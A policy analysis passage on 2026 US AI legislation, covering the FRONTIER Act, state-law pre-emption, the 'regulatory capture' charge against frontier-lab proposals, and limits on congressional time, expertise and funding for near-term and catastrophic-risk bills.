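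Safety advocates were divided over the FRONTIER Act. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". A group that works on AI auditing also praised it, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill still pre-empted state laws and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

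The revision removed most of the threat to laws on near-term risks. It also weakened the main reason for the alliance, because a group that cares only about children or privacy has less to lose from a bill that overrides only state laws on catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act also had a drawback for near-term work. It is based on the parts of the June draft that concern the Commerce Department, so the plans for Labor Department research on workers appear to have been left for another bill. Splitting a bill this way may improve its chances of passing, because fewer committees have to approve it. But the part on workers then needs its own sponsors, hearings and votes.

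### The proposals of autumn 2026 and the charge of regulatory capture

By July 2026 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were all calling for rules on frontier AI. In September, when extinction dominated the evening news, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI executives and researchers urging governments and rivals to restrain the whole field. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous training. It also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

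David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", an accusation he had also made in August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his argument that Anthropic uses fear to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, which eliminates competition from start-ups and open-source models. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that other critics have a similar worry, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process.

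The charge is plausible for a licensing system that covers everyone, but weaker for laws like SB 53 and the June draft, which put their heaviest duties on large developers. The industry has not been united behind such laws either. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a last attempt to stop SB 53, and Altman had supported the moratorium in 2025.

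If Sacks is right, the frontier proposals could harm near-term interests without displacing any bill on near-term risks. In 2023, Timnit Gebru and her co-authors named the concentration of power as an ongoing harm of AI, and rules that protected three companies from competition would make it worse. This is a reason to look closely at who has to comply with a law on catastrophic risk, but it isn't evidence that lawmakers neglected deepfakes to write one.

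### What lawmakers are short of

Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that on 15 September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The previous autumn, the two senators had introduced one bill on evaluating the risks of advanced AI and another to keep AI companions away from children. Two senators can easily sponsor bills on both near-term and long-term risks, but a vote of the full Senate is much harder to get, so they may have to choose which bill to push first.

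Before that, the usual bottleneck is committee time. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which decides when to take up many AI bills, and he was negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by late September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the few weeks between the November election and the new Congress. His reason was that the two parties had not agreed on a bill, so a free slot in the committee's schedule would not have been enough.

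Expertise may be even scarcer. Few congressional aides can draft rules for auditing an AI model, and those who spent seven weeks revising the FRONTIER Act had less time for its sponsors' other AI work. Advocacy groups have similar limits. Defending state laws from pre-emption leaves them less time to get new ones passed, whichever risk they care about. Joining forces helps because one campaign can defend laws on both near-term and long-term risks.

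AI companies have much larger budgets. Chalfant (2026) reports in *AI titans influencing regulation* that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were all starting to spend money on politics to influence AI rules. If a company pays to defeat a chatbot bill and a frontier bill in the same year, both become harder to pass, even though neither bill's supporters have taken anything away from the other's.

Laws on near-term and long-term risks can also rely on some of the same enforcement. A state office that collects reports of one kind of AI incident can learn to investigate others, but this depends on which harms the law covers. The June draft defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and SB 53 also covers only very large harms. A whistleblower rule limited to catastrophic risks would probably not protect an employee who reported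 that a chatbot was encouraging a single teenager to self-harm. Widening the definition would make the rule useful for both near-term and long-term risks, but would also give companies more reason to oppose it.

Some senators want the Senate to spend more time on AI. In September, Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee on AI (Keith, 2026). His fellow Democrat John Hickenlooper took up the idea after the midterm elections, in a letter of 19 November to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two contenders for their party's Senate leadership (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and listed young people's lost career prospects, families' energy bills and farmers' water alongside the risk of a catastrophe.

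Hickenlooper's proposals for regulation are less evenly divided between near-term and long-term risks. He wants independent testing of AI, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and possibly a ban on AI that improves itself without human control. He also calls for rules to hold AI companies accountable, which could cover near-term harms, but the letter contains no specific measure on entry-level jobs or water. A select committee would give senators more time to work on AI, but its members would still have to decide which of these problems to take up first.
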